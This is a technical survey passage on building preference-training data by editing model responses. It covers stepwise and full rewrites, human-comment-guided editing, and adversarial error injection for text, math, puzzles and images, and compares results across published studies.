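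| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edit in each chain | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Sample of the stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Stepwise edits scored 169 points higher than ordinary comparisons with human judges, a win rate of 73%. The 95% confidence interval is wide because there were so few prompts. It runs from 4 to 247 points, or a win rate from just over 50% to about 81%. The GPT-4 judge's interval, 207 to 291 points, is well above zero. Edited pairs therefore beat sampled pairs in this experiment, at least for one 8-billion-parameter model answering questions about documents.

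The model trained on ordinary comparisons had no SFT stage, which makes the two results harder to compare. SFT alone didn't improve the model's score, so it probably doesn't explain the whole lead. But it could have prepared the model to learn more from preference pairs, and Berger and colleagues' translation results suggest that combining the two can matter. Training on the ordinary comparisons after the same SFT stage would have tested this.

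There is no good evidence that stepwise edits are better than full rewrites. Human judges gave stepwise edits a 22-point lead, which corresponds to winning 53% of the time, but the confidence interval includes a 52-point deficit. With equal numbers of pairs, human judges put stepwise edits 8 points ahead, while the GPT-4 judge put full rewrites 15 points ahead.

The mathematics of DPO suggests why the two might be so close. Call the versions in a chain $y^{(0)}, \dots, y^{(n)}$, and recall that $h(y)$ is the rise in a response's log-probability since preference training began. The margins of the stepwise pairs add up to

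$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \beta\big[h(y^{(i+1)}) - h(y^{(i)})\big] = \beta\big[h(y^{(n)}) - h(y^{(0)})\big]$$

which is the margin of the full-rewrite pair. Each intermediate version is preferred in one pair and rejected in the next, so it cancels. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight, so a step on the whole chain moves the model in the same direction as a step on the full-rewrite pair. The two methods diverge later, because DPO gives more weight to pairs with small or negative margins. With APO-down the cancellation is incomplete even at the start, because that loss also lowers the probability of each preferred response.

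The choice of step seems to matter more than the number of steps. The first edits and the sample of stepwise edits both gave 277 pairs, each with one fault fixed, but the sample scored 95 points higher with human judges and 167 higher with GPT-4. The first edit always fixes the leftmost fault, so those pairs mostly concern the openings of answers, and their preferred responses still contain all the later faults. Joshi and He's concern that edits lack variety would apply here.

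CH-Wang and colleagues infer from the sample's score that marking a single span per answer can work well. The experiment does not fully support this inference. It sampled steps from fully marked answers and used a model already fine-tuned on fully corrected ones, neither of which would be available if annotators marked only one fault per answer.

Nobody checked that each step was an improvement. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that an intermediate version may be inconsistent in style or aims, and so worse than the version before it. For instance, an answer might be formal in its rewritten first half and chatty in the rest. Labeling that version as better than the previous one would then be wrong, even if the final version is better than the original.

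### HelpSteer3: written comments before the edit

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had one group of annotators describe a response's faults and another group fix them. The NVIDIA project recruited more than 7,000 annotators. Three to five people from the first group commented on each response in two to ten sentences, starting with a verdict on how helpful it was. The researchers kept the three comments whose verdicts agreed most and sent them to the second group, who edited the response accordingly. They left out responses that most annotators had called perfectly helpful, which needed no editing, or not helpful at all, which needed replacing.

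Editors produced 14,461 edited responses, and many of the edits were far from minimal. Average length changed by less than 100 characters for general, scientific and multilingual prompts, but coding responses grew by 782 characters on average, probably because editors added explanations and handled more cases. In one example, an editor turned a bare list of database queries about airline sales into six explained sections.

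HelpSteer3 also contains 3,274 cases with both a "good" and a "bad" edit of the same response. The bad edits were accidental because, according to the dataset's page, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the company had not made clear to its vendor that editors must follow the comments. The vendor later had some of the work redone. "Good" therefore means only that the edit follows the comments, and a "bad" edit may still improve the response.

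For a prompt about "tourism marriage", one comment said that a point about unique experiences was unnecessary. The good edit removed that point and left the others alone. The bad edit also removed it, but dropped a point about local economies and added advice on marrying legally at home first, which a reader might find useful. In another example, a user had rejected the model's claim that a firm called Power Gum LLC makes Power Gum. The good edit repeated the claim and added a fishing line of the same name, while in the bad edit the model admitted that it didn't know the maker. These labels would be misleading if used to train a model to answer prompts.

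Wang and colleagues first trained Llama 3.3 70B as an editor, using SFT to reproduce human edits given the prompt, response and comments. It returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the comments named clear faults. They attribute this to human edits keeping most of the original tokens, so that copying already gives a low SFT loss on most of the text. They then trained a reward model on equal numbers of two kinds of pair: a good edit against a bad one, and a good edit against the unchanged response. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the editor stopped returning plain copies.

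### Feedback and editing when a model answers

The finished system works at inference time, when a model is answering a user, and changes no weights. One model drafts an answer, a second writes comments on it, and a third edits it. Wang and colleagues tested the system on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, more than half of them about coding. A judge model compares the system's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

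| Model that drafts the answer | Win rate of the draft | After editing by 70B models | After editing by 8B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 85.0 | 87.0 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.4 | 74.8 | – |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47.5 | 76.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 34.0 | 15.8 |

(The editors in the last row and the last column were not trained with reinforcement learning.) Editing helped the strongest model least, and that model's 2-point gain is small given a margin of error of about 1.5 points on each score. The larger gains for Gemma and the small Llama may come partly from a bigger model rewriting their answers, as in CLAIR.

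The 8B editors made things worse, although CH-Wang and colleagues' 8B model had revised its own answers usefully. A likely reason is that a person had marked where each fault was for CH-Wang and colleagues' model, whereas the 8B editors relied on general comments from another 8B model.

Comments seemed to help on difficult prompts. On Nemotron's drafts, an editor trained without comments scored 84.5, lower than the unedited drafts, while a comparable editor with comments scored 86.4. On AlpacaEval's easier prompts, the editor without comments scored higher, at 67.4 compared with 64.4.

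Nemotron's score rose to 91.0 with eight drafts per prompt, many more comments and a reward model to choose the final answer. Choosing the best of 16 unedited answers gave 88.5. A newer selection model raised the score from 91.0 to 92.7, which briefly led the benchmark in March 2025. In a small human test of the full system, annotators found its answers better than Nemotron's own on 16 prompts, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If the system made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

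SFT on the system's final, edited answers also raised Llama-3.3-70B's Arena-Hard score from 62.4 to 88.8, without any editing at inference time. Wang and colleagues did not use the original drafts as rejected responses, so this result doesn't test preference training on the edits.

### Complaints that users make anyway

Ordinary users also point out faults in a model's responses. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimated that 26.5% of user messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, retry an earlier request and include feedback. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct use that feedback to rewrite the unsatisfactory answer, then paired the rewrite with the original for DPO. They discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original.

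However, they had replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. The users' complaints were therefore about answers no longer in the data, although Llama had the surrounding conversation when it wrote the replacements.

Their mathematics experiment avoided this mismatch by simulating the users. For each of 10,000 wrong solutions, a simulated user identified the faulty step without explaining the error or giving the answer. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The location of a fault can be useful feedback on its own when the model can work out the correction.

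Users don't always tell a chatbot what they dislike about its responses. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to record their private reactions while they used a chatbot. One traveller thought a packing list was generic and didn't account for the conference she was attending, but her next message only asked for a more structured version. The researchers report a 25.6% gain in win rate from preference training on rewrites guided by such reactions.

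A developer who keeps only the rewrites that a model judge prefers may discard some of the most useful ones, those that make the corrections users asked for. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without the user's feedback. Those made with it more often fixed the fault the user had named, but in one comparison a model judge preferred the revisions made without it by 57.3% to 28.9%.

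## Adversarial edits that put errors into facts, dialogue and reasoning

Adversarial editing takes less knowledge than improvement editing because it starts from a response that is already good, so the editor doesn't need to work out what is wrong with it. For example, a model that can't solve an arithmetic problem can still change a digit in a correct solution. It is harder to choose an error that is useful for training.

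The general procedure has five steps:

1. Take a response known to be good, such as a dataset's reference answer or a sampled solution that reaches the known result.
2. Choose a type of error.
3. Change only as much of the response as that error requires.
4. Check that the result still reads well and is really wrong.
5. Make the result the rejected response and the original the preferred one.

Two edits to the sentence "Collins stayed in orbit while Armstrong and Aldrin walked on the Moon" would fail the check in step 4 for different reasons. Swapping Armstrong and Aldrin changes two words but leaves the sentence true. Replacing Collins with Napoleon makes it false, but no target model would write it.

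The table gives the common distortions, with an example of each.

| Distortion | Good response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped entity | Michael Collins stayed in orbit. | Buzz Aldrin stayed in orbit. |
| Changed number or date | Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. | Apollo 11 landed in July 1968. |
| Negation | Collins did not walk on the Moon. | Collins walked on the Moon. |
| Reversed cause | The computer raised an alarm because it was overloaded. | The computer was overloaded because it raised an alarm. |
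| Altered condition | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. | Water boils at 100 °C at any altitude. |
| Contradiction | Two men landed, and the third stayed in orbit. | Two men landed, and all three stayed in orbit. |
| False step | 12 × 15 = 180, and 180 + 8 = 188. | 12 × 15 = 180, and 180 + 8 = 198. |

A reader can spot the contradiction without knowing anything about Apollo 11, but has to know the date to spot the changed year. If a long answer gives the year twice and an editor changes it only once, the rejected response is both false and inconsistent. *CECOR* (2026), which builds training data for correcting false claims, avoids such inconsistencies by breaking a claim into reasoning steps and putting an error into only one of them.

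Some edits damage the reasoning but leave every result correct. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), GPT-4.1 rewrote the two longest explanatory passages in a good solution so that they skipped steps or relied on a program's output. The researchers then used these rewrites as rejected responses for training GPT-4.1 itself. They kept only rewrites with the same intermediate and final results, so checking the final answer could not distinguish the two responses in a pair.

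### Filling blanks and writing from keywords

Early work on dialogue trained rankers, models that score possible replies to a conversation. A ranker usually learned from real replies and from random lines from other conversations. Because a random line is rarely on the right topic, the ranker could do well by matching topics alone. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, wanted replies that were on topic but wrong. They studied bad replies by people and machines and found seven kinds of error.

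| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong entity or actor | Told "I am so happy that you are doing okay", the speaker replies that a friend is always happy |
| Wrong time | Asked about plans for Monday, the speaker describes yesterday |
| Contradictory or extraneous detail | Asked about a hotel stay, the guest praises the concert |
| Wrong speaker | Asked what salary they expect, the applicant offers to pay for overtime |
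| Doesn't address the question | Asked to choose a main course, the diner talks about teaching a friend to make noodles |
| Wrong strategy, such as tone or purpose | Told that the paper clips are missing, the speaker says "great work" |
| Poor language | The reply is ungrammatical or repeats itself |

The mask-and-fill method starts from the real reply, an earlier line of the conversation or a similar reply retrieved from elsewhere. It blanks out at least two stretches of text at random, and a GPT-2 model fills the blanks. The model was trained to do this with the matching conversation as input. To produce a wrong reply, the method gives it an unrelated conversation instead, so the new words tend to fit that conversation rather than the real one. In the paper's example, the edited reply has a hotel guest enjoying "the marriage".

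A reply may still be acceptable after such a change, because most remarks have many good answers. Gupta and colleagues therefore stopped the model from putting the original words back and made closely related words a hundred times less likely. They also dropped results that differed from the original by fewer than two content words. This last rule conflicts with minimal editing, but changing one word often isn't enough to spoil a remark in a casual conversation, even though changing one digit is enough to falsify a date.

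The keyword-guided method writes a new reply, so it isn't strictly an edit. A GPT-2 model learns to write a reply from a conversation and a few keywords. It then receives keywords from the right conversation and the text of an unrelated one. Given "license" and a conversation about visiting a park, it wrote "We will bring our license and documents", which became a wrong answer to a question about how long it took to get a licence. A variant called Key-sem sometimes replaces a keyword with a related word, such as "holidays" for "christmas".

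Gupta and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on wrong replies from each method mixed with random ones. They tested it on wrong replies that crowd workers had written to be on topic. They also measured how well its scores correlated with 1,500 human ratings, mostly of replies by dialogue systems.

| Source of the wrong replies | Accuracy on crowd workers' replies | Correlation with human ratings |
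|---|---|---|
| Random lines only | 77.8% | 0.296 |
| Rule-based swaps and negations | 77.2% | 0.324 |
| Retrieved lines that share words with the conversation | 84.4% | 0.310 |
| Mask-and-fill | 87.5% | 0.338 |
| Keyword-guided (Key-sem) | 87.0% | 0.382 |
| Crowd workers | 91.2% | 0.348 |

Training on crowd workers' wrong replies was best for recognising other wrong replies by crowd workers, but training on Key-sem's replies gave better agreement with ratings of machines' replies. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imitate machines' errors. Similarly, rule-based swaps didn't help on the crowd workers' replies but improved the correlation with ratings of machines' replies, perhaps because real systems make more factual errors and contradict themselves more often. Artificial errors seem to be useful when they resemble the errors the trained model will later have to handle.

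### Asking a model for a named error

Newer models can introduce an error on request, without blanks or keywords. In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave the target model a question, a good answer and a description of an error, and told it to return only the answer with the error added. They used three types of error: correctness errors (wrong facts or calculations), logic errors and hallucinations (invented material). The good answers were the best-rated responses in UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each of its 64,000 prompts.

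Their examples vary in subtlety. For correctness, the edit changes an answer saying that exams are "not the only way" to measure knowledge so that it says they are the only way. For logic, the edit to an answer about Thoreau's metaphor of a man who hears a different drummer calls the man deaf. It also drops the whole second paragraph, so the two answers differ in length and completeness as well. For hallucination, the edit to an answer about science in Descartes' time replaces atoms with "tiny invisible fairies", a mistake that a chatbot hardly needs training to avoid. The original answer was already doubtful history, since it calls atoms the foundation of all knowledge.

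The main experiments used KTO, a loss that takes single responses labelled good or bad instead of comparing paired responses. The baseline used the same loss and the same good answers, but drew its bad answers at random from UltraFeedback's other three responses. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and the average over five other benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning, code and general knowledge. Each cell gives the score before training, after training with UltraFeedback's bad answers, and after training with injected errors.

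| Model | TruthfulQA | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 36.2 / 38.9 / 55.0 | 62.6 / 62.8 / 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.5 / 31.5 / 39.3 | 53.4 / 51.5 / 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 / 51.0 / 60.2 | 69.7 / 68.7 / 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.5 / 52.0 / 52.5 | 75.6 / 75.8 / 78.3 |

Rao and colleagues report an improvement for every model, but two of the seven scores in their overall average come from TruthfulQA. Without those two, Llama's average fell. Its score on hard reasoning problems dropped from 68.5 to 62.9. They suggest that poor injected errors may explain such declines. The gains in truthfulness are large for three of the four models, but the test only involves choosing between answers already written, which is close to what the models practise in this training.

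Specifying the type of error did not always help. When Qwen2.5-7B could introduce any type of error, its average over all seven scores rose from 64.3 to 68.5. An equal mixture of the three named types raised it to 70.2, and correctness errors alone raised it to 68.3. Most of the mixture's advantage came from TruthfulQA. On MATH, a set of competition problems, unspecified errors did slightly better than any named type or mixture.

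The number of errors mattered too. With unspecified errors, the average was 66.4 when each bad answer contained a few, 68.5 when it contained many, and 64.4 when it was almost entirely wrong. Answers with many errors taught the model more than answers with few, which weakens the case for minimal edits. Almost entirely wrong answers gave practically no benefit. They also read badly. A judge told to ignore factual errors gave them 3.5 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for the answers with many errors.

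Rao and colleagues also had a 72-billion-parameter model check whether each answer contained the intended error. It found the error in between 43,577 and 47,069 answers, depending on the type of error. If each type covered all 64,000 prompts, more than a quarter of the answers either lacked the intended error or contained one that the model failed to detect.

### Miscalculating one step

In mathematics, it is easier to check whether an edit has introduced an error. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, found that about three-quarters of Qwen2-7B's mistakes on MATH were slips within a step, such as a wrong sum or a dropped term. The overall plan of these solutions often looked sound. Their method, RISE, has the target model insert such slips into its own correct solutions.

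The model writes five solutions to a problem, and the researchers pick one with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer to form an ordinary sampled pair. The model then edits the correct solution step by step. Each step comes with a randomly chosen instruction, such as changing a number, deleting a term or swapping two terms, and the model must not mention the error.

Suppose the problem asks for the number of pencils in 12 boxes of 15, plus 8 loose ones. The model's correct solution is "Step 1: 12 × 15 = 180. Step 2: 180 + 8 = 188." Told to miscalculate step 2, it writes "180 + 8 = 198". The pair contains only the two versions of step 2, and both follow the problem and the correct step 1:

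| Part | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Shared context | The problem and "12 × 15 = 180" | The same |
| Step compared | 180 + 8 = 188 | 180 + 8 = 198 |

If each digit is a token, the tokens before the first digit of the result cancel in the DPO margin, so the contrast begins with the choice between 8 and 9. If the edit were in step 1, the pair would end after that step, and nobody would have to decide whether step 2 should carry the mistake forward.

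The researchers dropped edits whose edit distance was too large. For each problem, they then trained on the sampled pair plus one edited step for Qwen2 or three for Llama 3.1. They also added an SFT term that applies whenever a preferred response becomes less likely than before training. They did not check that each edited step was wrong, arguing that almost any change to a calculation breaks it. Swapping terms is an exception, since turning "180 + 8 = 188" into "8 + 180 = 188" gives a correct step labelled as an error.

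The training problems came mostly from collections of school mathematics and multiple-choice algebra. The table shows the results for Qwen2-7B. GSM8K contains school word problems, ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ZebraLogic (cells correct) | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 21.5 | 43.9 |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 87.8 | 59.1 | 12.5 | 31.1 |
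| DPO on sampled pairs | 88.3 | 58.2 | 20.8 | 45.1 |
| RISE | 88.4 | 59.9 | 23.2 | 47.5 |

RISE gained 7.7 points on MATH (the paper's headline figure is 7.9), but SFT on the same correct solutions gained 6.9 without using any wrong answers. RISE's benefit is clearer outside mathematics, where it avoided the serious loss of performance that SFT caused.

RISE scored 4.1 points higher on MATH at this size than Step-DPO, an earlier method that compares individual right and wrong steps and needs GPT-4 annotations. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2, Step-DPO was ahead by a point. RISE's advantage over DPO on sampled pairs also nearly disappeared on MATH with the newer Qwen2.5-7B, where RISE scored 75.06 and DPO scored 75.00.

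Some evidence suggests that the injected errors had the intended effect. GPT-4o classified the first mistake in each wrong solution, and a manual check confirmed its classification in 46 of 50 cases. RISE reduced wrong substitutions and omitted terms, while DPO on sampled pairs didn't. Misunderstandings of the problem became more common under both methods.

The type of error again made little difference. A mixture of error types gave 59.9 on MATH, while sets dominated by a single type gave between 58.6 and 59.0. When Xu and colleagues asked for an error without naming a type, the score was 59.7. A developer may not need a careful taxonomy of errors, provided that the errors are varied.

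### Wrong answers to puzzles

Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *DIARC*, applied the idea to puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. The model sees a few examples, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzle and its examples stay the same in both halves of a preference pair, and only the answer grid changes. The researchers made wrong answers in three ways:

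- They transformed the correct grid directly, using 28 operations such as shifting everything sideways, thinning shapes or randomly recolouring 5% of the cells.
- They took a program that solves the puzzle, reversed part of its rule and ran it on the new grid.
- They had GPT-5.4 edit the program for a particular puzzle into something close to its opposite.

Reversing a rule is a small edit to the program, but it can change most of the grid, so the wrong answer may be far from the right one in edit distance.

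The researchers ran SFT on correct answers, then DPO on the pairs. They tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on six puzzle collections. On ARC-AGI-1, the original collection, Llama-3.2-3B's score rose from 59.4% after SFT to 61.5% after DPO, Minitron-8B's from 71.3% to 72.4%, and Qwen3-4B's from 96.3% to 97.0%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 30.8% to 33.1%.

These gains are consistent but small. Qwen3-4B's gain amounts to three of the 400 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 test. The average gain of 2.48 points across all models and collections comes from choosing the best type of wrong answer separately for each result, while any single family of grid transformations averaged 1.7 to 2.0 points.

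Reversing the rule wasn't clearly more useful than recolouring a few cells, even though it seems much closer to a real reasoning error. On ARC-AGI-1, Llama reached 61.5% with random local changes to the grid and 60.3% with reversed rules, while Minitron did better with reversed rules. GPT-5.4's edits kept repeating the same few patterns. Llama scored 60.1% with edits to 100 puzzles but 59.1% with edits to 200, slightly below its score after SFT, and Yang and colleagues blame the repetition. They didn't compare any of these wrong answers with mistakes sampled from the target model.

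### Errors the model would make

A developer who injects an error into a response knows where the error is and what type it is. They can do this with any good response, even when the target model rarely errs on that prompt. Mistakes sampled from the model are ones it actually makes, but it may take an expert to find them among the irrelevant differences between the two responses.

Training helps less when the rejected answer contains an error that the model would never make. Suppose the target model gives the right answer to the pencil problem, 188, 60% of the time and a wrong answer, 178, the other 40%, and treat each number as one token. Training on a pair that rejects 178 raises the score of 188 and lowers that of 178. If each score moves by 0.5, the probability of the right answer rises to 80%. If the rejected answer is instead 988, which the model practically never gives, the same training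 still raises the score of 188, but lowering the score of 988 has almost no effect, so the probability of the right answer rises to only 71%.

The pair is still useful, but about half of the training signal is wasted. The DPO loss doesn't correct for this, because at the start of training every pair gets the same weight, however unlikely its rejected response is. In a real network the scores also aren't independent, so lowering the score of 988 could affect other answers in ways that are hard to predict.

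A crude error can also make the rejected response absurd or badly written, and the model can then learn to avoid absurdity or bad writing without learning anything about the fact in question. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, guarded against obvious errors in a related task. At OpenAI, they trained a GPT-4 model to criticise code, and paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors had to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though the rule wasn't strictly enforced. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untouched code, and the small ones struggled. A developer could run the same test on adversarial edits. If a simple classifier can pick out the rejected responses without seeing the prompts, the edits probably contain some recognisable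 pattern.

Inserted bugs were more severe on average than the bugs people had already found in ChatGPT's code, and harder for people to catch. They were also less natural, but they gave contractors a known fault to look for when comparing critiques. Contractors agreed less about critiques of unmodified code, and training on those comparisons produced worse critics. The final critic was trained mostly on inserted bugs, but contractors still preferred its critiques of natural bugs to human ones 63% of the time.

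Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) got a much less encouraging result in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They tried to train models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to notice and correct their own errors. They put errors into correct solutions to multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles, followed each error with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step, and ran SFT on the edited solutions.

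The injected errors were realistic by a demanding standard. For multiplication, the researchers took 100 real mistakes by each model and generated 10,000 artificial errors at the point where each mistake occurred. At least 95% of the real mistakes appeared, token for token, among the artificial ones. Even so, the models learned mainly to recognise injected errors:

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Real mistakes recognised |
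|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 on Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 on multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 on multiplication | 100% | 78% |

In the last case, the model corrected 99% of the injected errors but only 40% of the real ones, and in a quarter of the cases where it failed, it repeated the mistake. Wu and colleagues conclude that an error also has to fit its context. Real mistakes happen where the model is prone to go wrong, whereas the artificial ones were placed at random. This is a serious concern for adversarial edits, though the experiment tested whether a model can recover from an error already in the text, while a preference pair is meant to make the error less likely to occur.

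The fairest direct comparison for preference pairs comes from RISE, because the target model made the sampled mistakes. Xu and colleagues trained on each type of pair separately and then on both together.

| Pairs | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled mistakes only | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Injected errors only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
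| Both | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |

Training on injected errors worked about as well as training on real mistakes. The differences are well within the sampling error of roughly 0.7 points on MATH and 0.9 on GSM8K. Using both seems better, but it also meant training on more pairs. Without the extra SFT term, the combined score for Qwen2-7B on MATH was 59.4, so that term may account for part of the lead. Adding still more injected errors made Qwen2-7B worse, so the two kinds of pair may well complement each other.

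SeaPO's comparison looks far more favourable to injected errors. With DPO, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 69.4 after training on them and 64.8 after training on UltraFeedback's other responses. But those responses came from several other models and weren't always worse than the preferred ones. The result therefore shows that reliably injected errors can work better than noisy labels, but it is little evidence about the target model's own mistakes. More capable editors wrote more useful errors, though the gains levelled off. With KTO, the average rose from 64.3 before training to 66.4 with errors written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 70.2 with errors the target model wrote itself, and 71.0 with errors written by a 72-billion-parameter model.

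Developers can also inject errors only when they lack suitable mistakes from a model. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which trains models to extract what two narratives share and where they conflict, first looks for a suitable mistake by a weaker model. It rejects candidates that differ too much in size from the correct answer. If none is suitable, it makes a small change to the correct answer, using a tempting wrong item from the same two narratives. It also controls the proportions of omitted, added and replaced items. Replacements are the most common because they make an answer's length a poor clue to whether it is right.

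## Adversarial edits of answers about images, documents and tool use

Suppose an editor changes "There are four planes visible in the image" to "There are six planes visible in the image". Nothing in the wording shows which sentence is wrong, so a model has to look at the image to tell, whereas it can recognize that "180 + 8 = 198" is wrong without any context. Similarly, a model has to read the source document to tell an accurate summary from one an editor has made inaccurate.

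This only works if the wrong values vary. Suppose every training pair asks how many planes there are. Half the images show four and half show six, and each rejected answer gives the other number. A model that ignores the image has to give "four" the same lead $m$ over "six" every time, so its average DPO loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss is lowest at $m = 0$, where it equals 0.69, the same as before training. The model can't do better without using the image. But if "six" is the rejected answer in nine pairs out of ten, the model can cut its loss to about 0.33 by always favouring "four".

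*LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) calls this kind of shortcut a major problem in preference training for vision-language models, which often learn patterns in the text and overlook the image.

### Plausible mistakes about images

Yu and colleagues paid annotators to correct a model's image descriptions. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) avoided that cost by using GPT-4V to add believable mistakes to correct answers. Its method, POVID, started with 17,000 reference answers from a public set of questions about images, and GPT-4V was given each image along with the answer. In descriptions, GPT-4V added objects that tend to appear alongside those in the picture, altered the relations between objects, or changed attributes such as colour. For a picture of two men in a small boat with a television, the rejected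 description gives the men fishing poles, which are much more common in boats than televisions. In reasoning questions, GPT-4V could add errors to the reasoning and leave the final answer correct.

POVID also drew mistakes from the target model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers added noise to the image and, at each position, took the model's most probable word given the preceding words of the *correct* answer. In their example, the model gives "fork" a higher probability than the correct "plate" after a mention of a knife. With too much noise, it predicts "pixel". Because each word is predicted from the correct text, the rejected response stays close to the preferred one, but the predicted words may not form a coherent sentence.

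Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, measured the size of GPT-4V's edits in POVID. The preferred and rejected answers had an average edit distance of 30 words and an average length difference of 16 tokens, so a model could learn to separate them by style or length. For their own dataset, VaPR, the averages are 6 words and 3 tokens.

### How VaPR makes its edits

VaPR has 30,000 pairs. The preferred responses are reference answers from the data used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5, and GPT-4o edited them to produce the rejected ones. GPT-4o saw the question and the answer but not the image, because Wadhawan and colleagues consider language models more reliable with text than vision models are with pictures. They sorted the questions into ten categories and wrote a separate prompt for each, since general prompts often led to irrelevant or wordy changes. Four of the categories show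 the approach:

| Category | What GPT-4o had to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Every colour in the answer, to another realistic colour | A green kitchen counter becomes yellow |
| Count | Every number of objects, to another realistic number | Four planes become six |
| Size | The size of an object or scene | A mini refrigerator becomes full-sized |
| Spatial relation | Where things are | A man beside a baby elephant now stands far away from it |

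For colours, counts and long descriptions, the researchers also kept a penalty list of the substitutions GPT-4o had used most often. They barred GPT-4o from using these and updated the list after every ten edits. If GPT-4o used a barred value, it got a second attempt, and if that also failed, the example went back into the pool. The paper gives the length of the list as two values in one place and ten in another.

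The list makes it harder for a model to learn that "six" is always wrong, but it may create a subtler pattern. Because the list bars the usual colours, GPT-4o has to choose less common ones, and it turned an orange, blue and silver subway train into a pink, turquoise and white one. A model could reject that answer without looking at the train. Some edits are more useful because a model that relies on general expectations would choose the wrong answer. In one picture, a toilet stands outdoors in the woods, and the rejected answer puts it in the corner of a tiled bathroom.

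Yes-or-no questions are balanced in the same way as the four-and-six example. Half the preferred answers are "yes" and half are "no", and the edit reverses them. This seems to have worked on NaturalBench, a test that pairs similar images with questions whose answers differ between them. The original models said "yes" too often, and training reduced this tendency. The correction may have gone slightly too far, since the trained models said "no" more often than "yes".

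An editor that can't see the image can't confirm that its edit is false. In one pair, the preferred answer cites people sheltering from "pouring rain" as evidence that the weather is rainy, and the rejected answer has "light drizzle" instead. Both answers get the weather right. Such cases seem to be uncommon. Three annotators, including some of the researchers, checked 500 pairs and judged that 97% of the rejected answers were wrong in the intended way.

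Long descriptions are an exception to minimal editing. GPT-4o first listed the details in a description, then changed a random half to three-quarters of them, so each edited description contains many errors.

### What VaPR's edits contributed

Wadhawan and colleagues trained six models with DPO. The table shows the oldest 7-billion-parameter model and the newest. Each cell gives the scores before training, after SFT on VaPR's preferred answers, and after DPO on the pairs.

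| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-in-the-wild (open questions) | 64.8 / 64.0 / 76.2 | 101.4 / 80.2 / 101.5 |
| ConTextual (text within images) | 16.8 / 16.0 / 20.6 | 53.3 / 38.9 / 53.4 |
| MM-Vet (combined skills) | 30.9 / 30.0 / 32.9 | 71.0 / 59.0 / 72.4 |
| SEED-Bench (perception and reasoning) | 66.2 / 65.6 / 66.7 | 77.7 / 74.9 / 77.8 |
| CV-Bench (counting and spatial relations) | 62.1 / 59.5 / 62.9 | 80.1 / 69.4 / 81.1 |
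| MathVista (mathematics) | 30.1 / 29.5 / 30.8 | 58.6 / 56.8 / 59.8 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 35.4 / 34.9 / 35.7 | 50.9 / 48.1 / 50.6 |
| MMStar (perception and reasoning) | 32.6 / 31.7 / 34.7 | 61.9 / 56.1 / 62.5 |
| POPE (objects that aren't there) | 85.9 / 83.1 / 85.4 | 86.3 / 82.8 / 86.9 |
| NaturalBench (paired images) | 12.7 / 12.2 / 14.5 | 32.0 / 23.8 / 32.8 |

The gains are widespread but mostly small. LLaVA's average rose by 2.3 points, and half of that came from the LLaVA-in-the-wild benchmark, where GPT-4 grades the answers. Qwen's average rose by about 0.6 points.

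Training on counts and positions did not reliably improve those skills either. On CV-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B's counting score rose from 54.3 to 57.2, but its score for spatial relations fell from 71.2 to 70.8. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL's counting score fell slightly, while its score for spatial relations rose by 2.4 points.

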